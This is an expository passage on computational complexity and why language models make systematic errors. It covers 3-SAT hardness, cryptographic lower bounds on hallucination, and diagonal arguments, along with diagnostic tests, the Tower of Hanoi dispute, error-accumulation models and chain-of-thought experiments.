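Some problems are decidable but still have no feasible algorithm. Xu and colleagues also list Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but not multiplication, such as "every number is either even or one more than an even number." An algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every such algorithm needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c > 0. Their proof does not depend on a conjecture, so the bound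 would hold even if P equalled NP.

### 2-SAT and 3-SAT

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, gives several options, at least one of which must hold. Clauses have two options in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT.

Suppose a host is choosing guests under four conditions:

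- Leave out Ann or invite Bob.
- Leave out Bob or leave out Ann.
- Invite Ann or invite Carol.
- Leave out Carol or invite Ann.

Rejecting one option of a clause forces the other, so the host can follow a chain of consequences. Inviting Ann forces the host to invite Bob, which forces the host to leave out Ann. Leaving out Ann forces the host to invite Carol, which forces the host to invite Ann. Both choices lead to a contradiction, so no guest list works. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, both true and false lead to a contradiction, and an algorithm can check this in time proportional to the length of the formula.

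With the clause "invite Ann, Bob or Carol", leaving out Ann still leaves a choice between Bob and Carol. An algorithm may have to try one of them, follow the consequences and go back if that fails, and each further choice multiplies the combinations it may have to try. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and the best confirmed algorithms for it need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps in the worst case for n variables, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables and 3 × 10²³ for 200.

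If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on infinitely many formulas. Many other formulas are trivial to solve. For example, if every clause contains the literal x, setting x to true satisfies the whole formula.

### The difficulty peak in random 3-SAT

In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque looked for hard formulas by generating clauses at random. Difficulty for a standard search algorithm peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which half of the formulas were satisfiable. Long random formulas are nearly all satisfiable below a threshold ratio and nearly all unsatisfiable above it. Calculations from statistical physics put this threshold at about 4.27, but rigorous proofs only place it between about 3.5 and 4.5.

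The search sets variables one at a time and backs up whenever a clause fails. With few clauses, there are so many solutions that almost any sequence of choices leads to one. With many clauses, a contradiction appears after a few choices, and the search can discard all the assignments that begin that way. Near the threshold, solutions are rare or absent, but contradictions appear only after the search has set many variables. The search therefore has to explore many long dead ends.

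A random clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m solutions on average. For 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ at two clauses per variable and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ at eight. At 4.27 clauses per variable, a large share of the formulas have no solution, but the average is still about 200,000 because a few formulas have very many solutions.

The peak depends partly on the search method, so it does not prove that random 3-SAT is hard on average. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a different method, survey propagation, which finds solutions to very large random formulas at about 4.2 clauses per variable. But no known efficient algorithm can prove that typical formulas just above the threshold have no solution. Random 3-SAT is a useful test for language models because researchers can vary the difficulty without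 changing the length or wording of the questions much.

### Approximate answers: knapsack and maximum clique

When finding the best answer is NP-hard, finding a good one may or may not be hard. Knapsack is easy to approximate by rounding the items' values. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to fit in the bag alone, and the most valuable is worth 10,000. Rounding every value down to a whole number loses less than 1 per item, or less than 100 in total. The best packing is worth at least 10,000, so the loss is under 1%. Finer rounding reduces the possible loss, and the running time grows only in proportion to the precision.

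The maximum clique problem is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Building on work by Johan Håstad, David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, for any small constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks of n people that contain such a group of size n^(1−ε) from networks whose largest such group has size n^ε. With ε = 1/4 and n = 10,000, these sizes are 1,000 and 10. The theorem is about networks of growing size, so it does not prove that the problem is hard for networks of 10,000 people. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation in general.

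This is partly because any fixed guarantee for clique could be used to get a better one. Suppose an algorithm always found a group at least half as large as the largest. One can build a larger network whose members are ordered pairs of people from the original. Two pairs are connected if their first members are the same person or know each other, and likewise their second members. If the largest group in the original network has k people, the largest in the new one has k² pairs. The algorithm finds at least k²/2 of them, and these pairs must include at least k/√2 different people, who all know each other, in either the first position or the second. This improves the guarantee from 50% to 71%. Using lists of 70 people instead of pairs raises it to 99%. But other results show that guarantees arbitrarily close to 100% are impossible if P ≠ NP, so no fixed percentage is possible either.

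Unlike on knapsack, intractability could therefore explain even very poor answers on clique, provided the networks in question are hard ones.

### Hardness on average and cryptography

Researchers believe that some problems are hard on average, such as proving that random 3-SAT formulas have no solution and learning a parity from examples with a fixed share of wrong labels. They have to conjecture the hardness of each problem separately, because nobody has shown that P ≠ NP makes any problem in NP hard on average.

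Cryptography requires something stronger, a way to generate hard questions together with their answers. Multiplying two large random primes does this, since whoever chose the primes already knows the product's factors. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs are called one-way functions. If a cipher is secure, an efficient attacker without the key has only a negligible chance of decrypting a random message.

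Kalai and colleagues use this to derive an explicit error rate for language models. In their example, two parties share a secret key, and the questions have the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the encryption of a random message from a set M. The training text always gives the correct message, though "I don't know" would also be valid.

The proof applies their general bound on errors, whose classifier here has to tell correct pairs of message and encryption from an equal number of mismatched pairs. A classifier breaks the cipher to degree β if it misclassifies at most (1 − β)/2 of all these pairs, so β = 0 corresponds to tossing a coin and β = 1 to perfect classification. If the model's classifier does not reach degree β, its misclassification rate err_iiv is above (1 − β)/2. Each question has two valid responses and |M| − 1 wrong ones. The general bound therefore gives

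err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ.

With 128-bit messages and β = 0.001, a model whose miscalibration δ is near zero gives a wrong decryption at least 99.9% of the time. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but the training text never contains that answer, so its δ is 1 and the bound sets no minimum on its error rate.

All the questions use the same key, so this failure comes from a limit on learning. The task itself becomes intractable only if the key changes from one message to the next.

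### Pseudorandom data looks like noise

A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits, except with negligible advantage. A generator that turns 128-bit seeds into million-bit strings can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so its output is highly structured. A solver with unlimited time could read the first few hundred bits, try every seed and predict the rest.

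*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) studies what an efficient model learns from such data. It treats a trained model as a distribution μ that gives every n-bit string x a probability μ(x) that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. Let D be the distribution of the generator's output and U the uniform distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode strings from D with a code designed for μ. For this generator, KL(D‖U) is 1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits if every seed gives a different string.

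Fortnow proves that if μ fits the generator's output at least as well as U does, then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, so the model is almost exactly uniform. The proof uses the score f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n, the number of bits by which the model's code for x is longer than x itself:

1. Averaged over the generator's strings, f equals KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U). This is at most zero, because the model fits at least as well as U.
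2. Averaged over truly random strings, f equals KL(U‖μ), which is never negative.
3. An efficient program can compute f. If the two averages differed noticeably, that program could distinguish the generator's strings from random ones, and the generator would not be secure.
4. KL(U‖μ) can therefore exceed zero only by a negligible amount.

The proof also requires that μ does not give any string too small a probability. The softmax function at the end of a language model ensures this as long as its inputs are not too large. Fortnow shows that μ and U are still statistically close without this condition.

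An efficient model can therefore do no better than guess each bit, with about a one-half chance of being right, as if the necessary information were missing. Yet the earlier bits determine the later ones. Repeated sampling would give a mixture of zeros and ones, with no sign that the sequence has a structure.

The theorem applies to models that compute probabilities for strings, as next-token predictors do. An efficient program can still sample exactly from D by picking a random seed and running the generator, but it has no efficient way to compute the probability of a given string.

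Fortnow adds that if secure ciphers exist, no efficient learner can always find the best-fitting model, because the model that best fits a set of messages paired with their encryptions under one fixed key would contain that key.

A related result concerns generating new examples instead of fitting a distribution. In *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) construct artificial languages from a random function H that everyone can query. Each language has a secret λ-bit seed b, and its i-th element consists of λ, i and the λ-bit value H(b, i). The generator sees more and more elements of one language and must produce new ones.

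A generator with unlimited computation never makes a mistake, because it can find all the seeds consistent with the elements so far, then search for a number i at which they all give the same value. A generator limited to polynomially many queries is almost certain to miss the secret seed, so it has to guess the value. With λ = 128 and 10¹⁸ queries, its chance of producing a new element is at most about 3 × 10⁻²¹. For every such generator, there are some languages on which the number of mistakes grows exponentially with λ.

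The information needed for perfect generation is present, so the difficulty is purely computational. But the proof relies on an ideal random function, which no program provides, and no one knows whether any natural family of languages poses the same difficulty.

### The argument that every model must err

Xu and colleagues claim more generally that no computable language model can avoid hallucination. They define a correct answer f(s) for every possible input string s, and prove that for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable f on which every model on the list fails. The list may include every stage of every model's training.

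The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists the models in rows and the inputs in columns, then makes the correct answer to each input differ from the answer on the diagonal. In this example, each correct answer is one more than the diagonal entry:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
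| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer f | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Model 0 is wrong on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on. Xu and colleagues force infinitely many errors by choosing each f(s) to differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so model 2 is wrong on input 2 and every later input. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the argument to models that give random answers by making each model's most probable answer wrong on some input. Such an error is systematic in the sense used here.

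The result depends on choosing f after the models. For one finished model that always gives the same answer to a question, f could be that answer with a word added. A program could compute this f by running the model and adding the word, so f is no harder to compute than the model's own output. The theorem proves that every model fails on some possible set of correct answers. It does not prove that every model fails on the correct answers to any particular set of real questions.

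Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this does not follow. A calculator, for example, gives correct answers to sums it has never received before. The diagonal argument can make it wrong only by choosing an f in which 3 + 8 is not 11. Undecidable problems are a better basis for claims about real questions, since their correct answers do not depend on the model.

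*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further and claims that the argument establishes hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". But infinitely many errors can be very rare. For example, infinitely many possible questions are longer than 40 characters, but if a question has n characters with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of getting any of them is less than one in a trillion.

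*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. The theorem holds for any fixed distribution of questions, whether or not the correct answers are computable. Given enough training examples, all correct and drawn from this distribution, a suitable learner can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. The trained model may still be wrong on infinitely many questions.

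Suzuki and colleagues' learner memorises every answer and returns an empty string for unfamiliar questions. It needs enough examples to include nearly every question up to some length. With 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of length 20, so this is not a practical way to build a model. They also prove that, without assumptions about the correct answers, a similarly large dataset is unavoidable in the worst case. Their result shows that a model that makes infinitely many errors need not make them often, but it does not predict a low error rate for real models.

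The other reply is that a model may answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator can avoid errors by declining every question it can't answer with them. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers unfamiliar questions never hallucinates, but argue that if it answers even one, diagonalisation can make that answer wrong. Their argument again requires choosing the correct answers so that they contradict the model, which is impossible for a fixed subject such as arithmetic.

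No program can correctly answer every question in an undecidable problem, but here too a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. For example, a program can search for a proof for an hour, answer "yes" if it finds one and otherwise say "I don't know". It never gives a wrong answer, but it leaves infinitely many questions unanswered.

### How much hardness matters in practice

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern argues that complexity theory sets few useful limits on what AI systems can achieve. He is responding to a claim that even a much more capable system would solve only slightly larger problems than people can, because many important problems are NP-hard. He objects that real problems rarely require an exact answer for every possible input.

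The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet Gwern reports exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a 2007 tour of 1,904,711 places that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. SAT solvers also handle very large formulas that come from practical problems. One satellite planning problem became a formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and a solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking.

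These examples are strong evidence against predicting that a model will fail at a task merely because its general form is NP-hard. They do not contradict the hardness theorems, because the formulas have structure that solvers can exploit and the world tour is only approximately optimal. Worst-case inputs matter more when an opponent chooses the input. Gwern gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but on some lists takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. An attacker can use such lists to overload a server.

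Cryptography closes off most of the ways around hardness that work for delivery routes:

| Way around worst-case hardness | Planning delivery routes | Decrypting without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs are easier | Often works | Random keys make typical inputs hard |
| An approximate answer is enough | Often works | A secure cipher also hides partial information |
| Inputs have useful structure | Roads and distances provide it | Designers try to remove it |
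| Faster hardware | Allows longer routes | Ten more key bits cancel a thousandfold speed-up |

In 2022, Fortnow coined the name "Optiland" for a world in which many of the expected benefits of P = NP arrive while cryptography remains secure, and he argues that machine learning is bringing such a world about. If he is right, hardness limits models most reliably on tasks that people designed to be hard.

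Gwern doubts that computational hardness is decisive even in computer security. He cites Edward Snowden's leaks, which show that the US National Security Agency intercepts hardware, exploits software bugs and obtains keys instead of breaking strong ciphers. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important parts of a system's security. But attackers use these methods partly because breaking the cipher directly is infeasible. Stealing a key changes the task, because it gives the attacker information that they could not feasibly recover from the encrypted message. An agent with access to the computer that stores the key may be able to steal it, but a model that receives only the encrypted message cannot.

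## Finding the cause of a failure in practice

A wrong answer does not show what caused it. Before looking for a cause, a tester should check that the question has a correct answer, that this answer fits within the output limit, and that the model still gets the question wrong when asked again. Five tests can then narrow down the cause of a systematic error:

1. Increase the input size, such as the number of digits or variables, and keep the rest of the question the same.
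2. Switch written reasoning on and off for the same questions.
3. Compare two similar tasks on either side of a complexity boundary, such as 2-SAT and 3-SAT.
4. Run a classical solver, meaning a conventional program for the task, on the same inputs and measure how its running time grows.
5. Probe the model's internal states for the intermediate results that a correct procedure would produce.

The table gives the result that each cause predicts. The last column lists the causes that a test cannot tell apart.

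| Test | Representation limit | Learning limit | Execution error | Intractability | Predictions that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger inputs | Accuracy falls when the input needs more steps than the layers provide | Accuracy falls beyond the training lengths, or is low at every length | Accuracy falls as small errors add up | Accuracy falls as the search grows | All four |
| Written reasoning | Large gain | Gain if training taught the written steps | Some gain, then errors on longer inputs | Little gain on hard inputs | The three algorithmic limitations |
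| Matched tasks | Failure wherever many steps depend on one another | Failure on the less familiar task | Failure on the task with more steps | Failure on the hard task only | All four, if the hard task is also longer and less familiar |
| Classical solver | Fast | Fast | Fast | Running time soon becomes impractical | The three algorithmic limitations |
| Internal states | Necessary results missing | Results missing, or signs of a shortcut | Correct results up to the first slip | No trace of the answer | All except execution error |

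The classical solver gives the clearest evidence about intractability. If it is fast, a feasible algorithm exists for those inputs, but a better program may still exist even if it is slow. The comparison also has to account for how many steps the model can take, since a computer can carry out a billion steps in a second, but a model without tools can write only as many as its output limit allows.

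Small inputs help distinguish the three algorithmic limitations. If a model fails at a size where suitable weights certainly exist, as one did on eight-bit parity in the October 2026 comparison of theories, the failure is evidence of a learning limit.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg before moving the largest disk, and then move them again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

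The Tower of Hanoi solution is long, but each move is easy to find. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A short loop can therefore solve the puzzle, so a model's failure is due to an algorithmic limitation whenever the list of moves fits within the output limit.

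Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, took 25 samples at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

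Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles measured output length instead of reasoning. Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so a 64,000-token limit makes 13 disks impossible. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models choose to stop early. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long.

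But a decision to stop does not explain illegal moves. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first error occurred. With eight disks, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves. With ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a similar failure by the small model Qwen3-4B on seven disks. After 22 correct moves, it tried to move disk 5 from the first peg to the third. In the shortest solution, that move comes at step 16, so the model had apparently lost track of the disk. It continued with invalid moves and claimed success at move 63, although the puzzle takes 127.

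Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This is evidence that the models can state the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether they can carry it out. Programs for this famous puzzle are also common in training data.

To remove the effect of output length, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. With ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, the model still struggled at around eight disks. Every request had to succeed, so even a small chance of error in each one could produce this result. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, with problems starting at four disks. The copies usually made legal moves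 but went back and forth without finishing.

The other objection concerned river crossing, a puzzle about actors and their agents in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple test had counted failures on these puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles, but noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

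Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could transport 100 pairs in a boat for four. An easy solution is to keep one pair in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time, which requires 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. A long answer is therefore not enough to make a model fail.

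Some details suggest that the models did not follow one fixed procedure for the Tower of Hanoi either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for 12 disks are the same as the solution for ten, so a model following a fixed procedure should on average fail at the same point in both. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that performance depends partly on which puzzles were common in training. The Tower of Hanoi failures therefore probably come from both learning limits and execution errors.

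### A formula for accumulated errors

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. The model then failed completely at eight disks, compared with 18.2% accuracy under ordinary sampling. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but small errors inside the forward pass can still make the wrong token the most probable one.

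In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that such errors accumulate because attention gives some weight to irrelevant tokens. They compare a model with an imaginary transformer that performs the task perfectly. The error vector is the difference between the two transformers' final vectors, and the model outputs a wrong token when this vector is longer than a threshold τ.

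Let c be the complexity of the task, such as the number of digits in an addition. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error vector in an answer has q independent components, each with a normal distribution, mean zero and variance σ²c². The variance grows with c² instead of c because tokens such as digits come from a small set, so repeated errors tend to push in the same direction. With r = qσ²/τ², the probability that the whole answer is correct is

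a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which plausible wrong tokens lie. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

For q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, to a model that makes independent slips at a constant rate, chosen so that both have the same accuracy at c = 100.

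| Complexity c | Accumulated errors | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy is almost perfect on short inputs but drops quickly as they get longer. A tester could mistake this drop for a sudden loss of reasoning ability, although the underlying noise grows smoothly.

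Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a series of linear functions, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, binary addition, multiplication and two versions of decimal addition. They usually took 200 samples at each size.

Their Tower of Hanoi test supplied the algorithm and asked for the first c moves with ten disks. To find which disk to move at step n, the model had to write n in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. The disk labels were scrambled so that memorised solutions would not work. The formula matched the results, and its fitted parameters imply that accuracy falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Flash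 and 130 for Pro. Because the models were given the method, these failures are execution errors.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary decimal addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their assumption that a model uses a single procedure. They therefore wrote a second prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, add them in pairs and carry. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models. The result supports their explanation, but they devised the explanation after the formula had failed.

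In a typical error shown in the slides for Raju and Netrapalli's paper, a model answered 12556479065 for 9627541239 + 2928938366, instead of 12556479605. The answer has the right digits, but two of them are swapped. A model with no method for addition would be unlikely to come so close.

A good fit does not establish the mechanism, because other processes could produce similar curves. The data fit about equally well if the variance grows with c instead of c², so they do not show whether repeated errors push in the same direction. The parameter q is also hard to interpret. It ranged from 0.56 to 13.9 among the cases that fitted, and 0.56 makes little sense as a number of directions.

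Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. Raju and Netrapalli reasoned that if attention to the wrong digits causes errors, labelling each digit should help. They told Flash to multiply numbers by turning them into polynomials, so that a 7 in the hundreds place became 7x². The fitted noise r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

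### Switching reasoning on and off

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning on five benchmarks, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B and up to 800 questions per benchmark. For most questions, the models could write only 32 or 64 tokens when answering directly, but up to 2,048 with reasoning.

Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and by 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by estimated serial depth, the number of steps that depend on earlier ones. The estimate was the number of calculator steps in the solution for GSM8K and the number of equations in the problem for MATH. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B.

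| Estimated steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with reasoning | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct answers became much less accurate as the number of steps increased, while the accuracy of answers with reasoning hardly changed. To check whether the models had memorised GSM8K, Kurtulush repeated the test with different names and numbers. The gain from reasoning was still 60 to 65 points, so memorisation does not explain it.

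The results rule out intractability for most of these problems, because the same models could solve them with reasoning. They do not show whether the failures came from limits on what the models can represent or on what they learned. The study took its hypotheses from the layer bound of Chen and colleagues, but Kurtulush acknowledges that this bound does not apply to prompts of realistic length. Most GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, so the TC0 limit does not prevent models from solving them either. The experiment also changed two things at once, because reasoning gave the models both a place to store results and more computation.

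Two other results are harder to fit into this account. Kurtulush predicted that reasoning would reduce accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it did not. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, reasoning raised accuracy by 23.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it by 28.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter one. The study's breakdown of HumanEval by depth is unreliable, because the larger model's direct scores in the separate groups imply an average of about 16%, but its reported overall score is 62.2%.

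Everyday benchmarks are also hard to assign to complexity classes. Kurtulush labelled each benchmark with one theoretical task, such as parity for ARC-Challenge, and then had another language model label each question. The two sets of labels agreed on only 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. Comparing tasks across a complexity boundary therefore works better with problems whose complexity is known.

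### 2-SAT, 3-SAT and a solver

2-SAT and 3-SAT problems can be worded almost identically, but only 3-SAT is NP-complete. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas and more than 700 2-SAT formulas. The classical solver MiniSat determined the correct answer for each formula.

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, a range that includes the threshold for random 3-SAT. As expected, MiniSat made the most decisions near the threshold. When asked how many decisions they had made, the models gave numbers that showed no such peak. Claude 3.5 Haiku's numbers rose noticeably, but its answers did not follow the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas. A model can write any number regardless of how it searched, so these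 reports are poor evidence about its search.

Many models scored high because they tended to call every formula satisfiable, which is nearly always correct at 3.5 clauses per variable. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) recommends avoiding such easy cases by using only settings where 35% to 65% of the problems are satisfiable.

Zhang and colleagues built pairs of formulas that differ as little as possible, with one satisfiable and the other not. The paired score counts a pair only if the model classifies both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has 50% accuracy and an F1 score (a common measure of classification) of 67%, but a paired score of zero. A model that guesses at random gets a paired score of 25%. Models with higher paired scores also tended to give assignments that satisfied the formulas, which suggests that the score reflects more than luck.

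GPT-5, DeepSeek-reasoner and o1 had very high paired scores on 2-SAT, even with more than 50 variables. On 3-SAT, their ability was very limited, particularly beyond 25 variables. Intractability predicts this pattern, but these formulas are not intractable for a computer, since MiniSat solved every formula in the study.

The answer could be different for a model that has to write out its search within a token limit. A 3-SAT search usually takes many more steps than a 2-SAT search, so execution errors would also make the model do worse on 3-SAT. A tester could control for this by choosing 2-SAT and 3-SAT formulas that require about the same number of solver steps. If the model still did worse on 3-SAT, the length of the search would not be the reason.

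Zhang and colleagues also translated SAT formulas into vertex cover, which involves deciding whether a limited number of points can touch every line in a network, and into problems about packing objects in three dimensions. Most models gave the same answer to both versions on more than 80% of problems. They may have used the same method for both versions, but a model that always answered "yes" would also give matching answers on every problem.

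### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's vectors. For the five-cup problem, a researcher could train a probe to predict the order of the cups after each rearrangement. If the probe works on new lists, the vectors contain that information. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher can alter the vectors to represent a different order and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

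Raju and Netrapalli cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin and colleagues traced simple arithmetic to a collection of heuristics. Individual neurons responded to patterns in the numbers and favoured certain answers, and no single part of the network carried out a complete procedure. This points to a learning limit. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and Sachan found that probes could often read the correct sum of three-digit numbers from a model's vectors even when its answer was wrong. In those cases, the model had the information but failed to use it.

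A probe may find nothing because it is too simple. But a successful probe would be strong evidence against intractability. If it could reliably extract correct decryptions from a network that did not have the key, the network and the probe would together be a feasible algorithm for breaking the cipher.

The chain of thought is easier to inspect. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the attempted solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and checked them with puzzle simulators. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then continued with wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, correct solutions tended to come later, and on the hardest puzzles the model found none. The failure therefore occurred during the reasoning rather than when the model copied out its final answer. Written reasoning is still an imperfect record of the computation, because its steps can disagree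 with the final answer.

### What the spread of wrong answers reveals

A tester who cannot inspect the model can still sample the same question many times. It is tempting to read identical wrong answers as a sign of a bad method and scattered ones as a sign of a hard problem. But either cause can produce either pattern:

| Cause | Same wrong answer each time | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
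| Weak method for a feasible task | Calling every 2-SAT formula satisfiable | Adding long numbers with a slip in a different place each time |
| No feasible algorithm | Filling a large knapsack by value per kilogram, which gives the same imperfect packing | Guessing the decryption of a message |

The form of the question also affects whether wrong answers match. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all wrong answers to it are identical, whatever their cause. If the tester asks for a satisfying assignment instead, the same model's wrong answers may differ.

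Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer, but longer reasoning could just be a sign of a harder question. To separate these effects, they split the samples for each question at the median length. On GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, errors were much less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. On SWE-bench, where models fix faults in software, they found the same pattern when they split the samples by number of actions. Longer attempts give the answers more chances to diverge, whether the model makes slips or searches a large space without success.

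Model size had less effect on this pattern. On GPQA questions that required similar amounts of reasoning, errors were about equally consistent across all Qwen3 sizes, even though the larger models were more accurate. The spread is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answers than of whether a feasible algorithm exists.

### Why current failure is weak evidence of intractability

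The benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a failure can disappear. It consists of very difficult mathematics problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI released it in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

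The corrections account for only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports that the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original set.

These problems were not intractable, despite the 2025 score. The benchmark had known answers, which was already a reason to doubt that the problems were intractable, since somebody had usually worked those answers out. Cryptography is an exception because its hard questions can be generated together with their answers. Even there, the evidence for intractability comes from specialists' failed attacks, and a language model's failure adds almost nothing to it.

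## Correcting errors by sampling more answers

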